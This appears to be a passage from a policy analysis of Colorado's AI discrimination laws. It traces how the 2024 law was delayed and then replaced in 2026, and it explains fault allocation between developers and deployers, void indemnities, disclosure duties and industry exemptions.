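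The Colorado Bankers Association testified as neutral. The committee's bill exempted insured banks' anti-fraud tools from the disclosures owed to affected people and let banks combine several notices into one, which may be why the bankers did not object. The bill also included joint liability, which the bankers neither pushed for nor publicly opposed. No hospital, insurance or retail association appears on the list of speakers, although health care companies had hired lobbyists.

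Other deployers worried about liability and costs. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer of the governor's technology office, told the committee that joint liability could expose the state to "substantial legal liability" if a vendor misused an AI system. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora asked legislators to stop the 2024 law from taking effect as planned, citing jobs and millions of dollars in implementation costs (Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025)). A business chamber leader told Colorado Politics (2025) that small businesses could not afford the law.

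Some businesses may well have accepted Sunday's framework. The Colorado Sun described it as a tentative deal among consumer advocates, "some in the tech industry and others", so technology companies were apparently divided. But Rodriguez named no business that had agreed, and the state Chamber clearly had not. After the talks collapsed, the Chamber's leader, Loren Furman, thanked Rodriguez for giving businesses more time instead of "pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process". The dispute was therefore not simply between large technology companies and everyone else.

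Rodriguez had already withdrawn the liability amendment so that negotiations could continue. On Monday he replaced his whole bill with one delaying the 2024 law from 1 February to 30 June 2026. His co-sponsor, Representative Brianna Titone, took her name off the bill in protest. Polis signed the delay on 28 August, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

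### How the replacement passed

Simon considered the delay a sign of the law's resilience, because the industry had won no exemptions and no protection from liability. Less than nine months later, the legislature replaced the law.

Most of the new liability rules first appeared in a March 2026 draft, the AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). The draft does not name the group's members, but it has special provisions for insurers, hospitals, lenders, schools and drug makers. Film companies and publishers had similarly negotiated exemptions from the software law UCITA.

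On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law while a lawsuit against it continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). This probably weakened the law's supporters, who could no longer count on it taking effect in June if talks failed. Four days later, Rodriguez introduced the new bill, which Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) described as "designed to appease the tech industry".

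Rodriguez was unhappy that the bill was less comprehensive. According to Westword, he told a committee on 5 May that the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, thirteen days after its introduction.

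The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 duties formally remained law after 30 June. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce them that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

### Who pays under the new law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care or public services. When someone sues over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The law does not create joint and several liability, but it leaves in place any that existing law permits.

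A developer is liable under these rules only if its tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. In the example, the vendor sold its tool for screening applicants, so it owes $210,000 and the retailer owes $90,000. If the retailer had instead ranked interviews using software meant for customers' phone calls, the vendor would owe nothing under these rules.

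The vendor owes its share directly to the applicant, so a liability cap does not reduce it. This is better for the retailer than having to recover the money afterwards, but the retailer may have this advantage only if the vendor is in the case. If the applicant sues only the retailer, the retailer's lawyers will want to bring the vendor in, and the law preserves the existing procedures for doing so.

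The law applies much less to the labs. It excludes a chatbot or similar tool if nobody markets, configures or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its content for them. An employer that ignores such a policy and asks a general-purpose model to rank applicants may bring the tool within the law by intending it for that use, but the lab is still not liable under the new rules for a use it did not intend or sell the model for. If a software firm builds a hiring product on the model, the firm becomes the developer. The lab also counts as a developer only if it knowingly supplied its model as a component for that purpose.

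Labs therefore have a strong reason to forbid such uses in their standard terms. The EU's AI Act similarly lets suppliers avoid having to help a customer by ruling out high-risk uses. Software firms that sell hiring tools cannot forbid these uses without giving up their market.

### Which indemnities are void

The law voids some indemnities, but law firms describe the scope of the ban differently. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes it broadly, while Holland & Knight (2026) and Ogletree Deakins read it as covering only clauses that protect a party from the consequences of its own discriminatory acts.

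The text supports the narrower reading. The vendor cannot make the retailer cover the $210,000 that results from the vendor's own violation of anti-discrimination law, and the retailer cannot pass its own $90,000 to the vendor. The ban does not cover copyright claims, data breaches or wrong answers about loans. It also does not protect a deployer that used a tool for a purpose its developer neither intended nor sold it for, if the developer had provided the required documentation. Both businesses may still buy insurance.

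The working group's draft voided an indemnity for a vendor's own discrimination "to that extent", so a court would have removed only the part about discrimination. The final text omits those words and makes "the provision" void, which may matter to customers with broad indemnities. A retailer could argue that a clause covering every claim about its applications fails completely if it also covers the vendor's own discrimination. A vendor would point to the sentence that preserves other contract terms between businesses. A court seems more likely to remove only the part about discrimination, but a careful vendor will probably split its indemnity into separate clauses.

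Colorado already has a similar rule for construction. *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* generally bars construction contracts from making one company pay for injuries or damage caused by another's negligence. Legislators reasoned that making every business responsible for its own actions would help construction companies get insurance and would improve quality and safety. The same argument applies to a software vendor, which has less reason to test for bias if its customers must cover the damages.

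Law firms' summaries could also confuse readers about the 2024 law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon contrasts the new fault allocation with joint and several liability, but the 2024 law imposed no joint liability. Only Rodriguez's unsuccessful proposals of August 2025 included that rule. Krieg DeVault writes that the 2024 law created a "free-standing" cause of action for algorithmic discrimination, but only the attorney general could have used it. Rejected applicants would have had to sue under older anti-discrimination law, as they still must.

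### What developers must tell deployers

From January, a developer must give each deployer a description of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data. It must also provide instructions for monitoring the tool and for human review of its output, and give notice of material updates "within a reasonable time". A model update that changed how the tool ranked applicants would count as material. But the law does not require notice before the update takes effect, so the retailer might reject people using the updated tool before learning of the change.

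The 2024 law would have given deployers more information than the new law does. Developers would have had to describe how they had tested a system's performance, examined its training data for bias, and tried to reduce discrimination. They would also have had to warn customers within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably caused discrimination. The new law sets no such deadline, although a newly discovered bias would probably count as a change in the tool's limitations.

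The old law also required vendors to disclose "reasonably foreseeable" limitations, while the new law requires them to disclose only known ones. A vendor that never tests its tool on older applicants therefore has no known age bias to disclose. Fault allocation may partly correct this, because a court could treat the failure to test as fault. But that would happen only after someone had sued, too late to help a retailer choose between two tools.

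Hospitals gave up most of this information in exchange for lighter duties. Except in employment decisions, the documentation rules do not apply to health care providers covered by federal privacy law, or to vendors that handle patient data for them. They also do not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees. A company that supplies a hospital with a sepsis alert will therefore often have no duty under the Colorado law to describe the alert's training data. The federal model card rule, which hospital associations tried to save, ends on 28 December 2026, four days before Colorado's law takes effect.

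The working group's draft would have exempted hospitals from the liability rules too, except in employment decisions. The final version keeps hospitals under those rules, so if a patient sues a hospital for discrimination, the hospital can probably still ask the court to assign part of the fault to the vendor. It will have to support that request with whatever information it obtained through its contract.

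Insurers did better because the law treats them as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's existing statute on insurers' algorithms. It does not expressly relieve their vendors of the duty to provide information, however. Lenders that already send federal notices about credit decisions can often use the same notices to comply with Colorado's law.

### Who came out ahead

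| Issue | 2024 law | August 2025 proposal | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None | None |
| Deployer's risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required | None | None |
| Developer's information for deployers | Detailed, including testing | Risk analysis and steps taken to reduce risks | Uses, training data categories, known limitations and updates |
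| Division of damages | No special rule | Joint and several liability | Fault allocation |
| Indemnity for a party's own discrimination | No special rule | No special rule | Void |

Deployers gained the most from the final law, at least compared with the 2024 version. They no longer need a risk management programme or yearly assessments, and an employer can ask a court to assign part of the damages to its vendor. They still have to notify people that they use such a tool, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. If the vendor doesn't supply all the details a consumer requests, the deployer only has to pass on what it received.

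Developers avoided joint liability and were freed from their own duty of care. But they accepted fault allocation and the ban on indemnities, which is more than Price offered when he argued that both parties should not be liable. A large vendor may not mind much, because it could already afford its own share of damages and no longer risks paying a bankrupt customer's share.

Rejected applicants and borrowers gained little. They get notices, but they bear the loss when one of the businesses at fault cannot pay, and only the attorney general can sue to enforce the new duties. For the first three years, he must generally give a business 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless it violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

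The business community counted the rewrite among its main victories of the year, according to Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026). At the start of the session, it had asked legislators to "do no harm". Developers and deployers could unite behind that request, and removing the governance duties relieved both. The Chamber had not asked, in its alert or its testimony in August 2025, for the indemnity ban, one of the few parts of the new law that clearly favours a small customer over its vendor.
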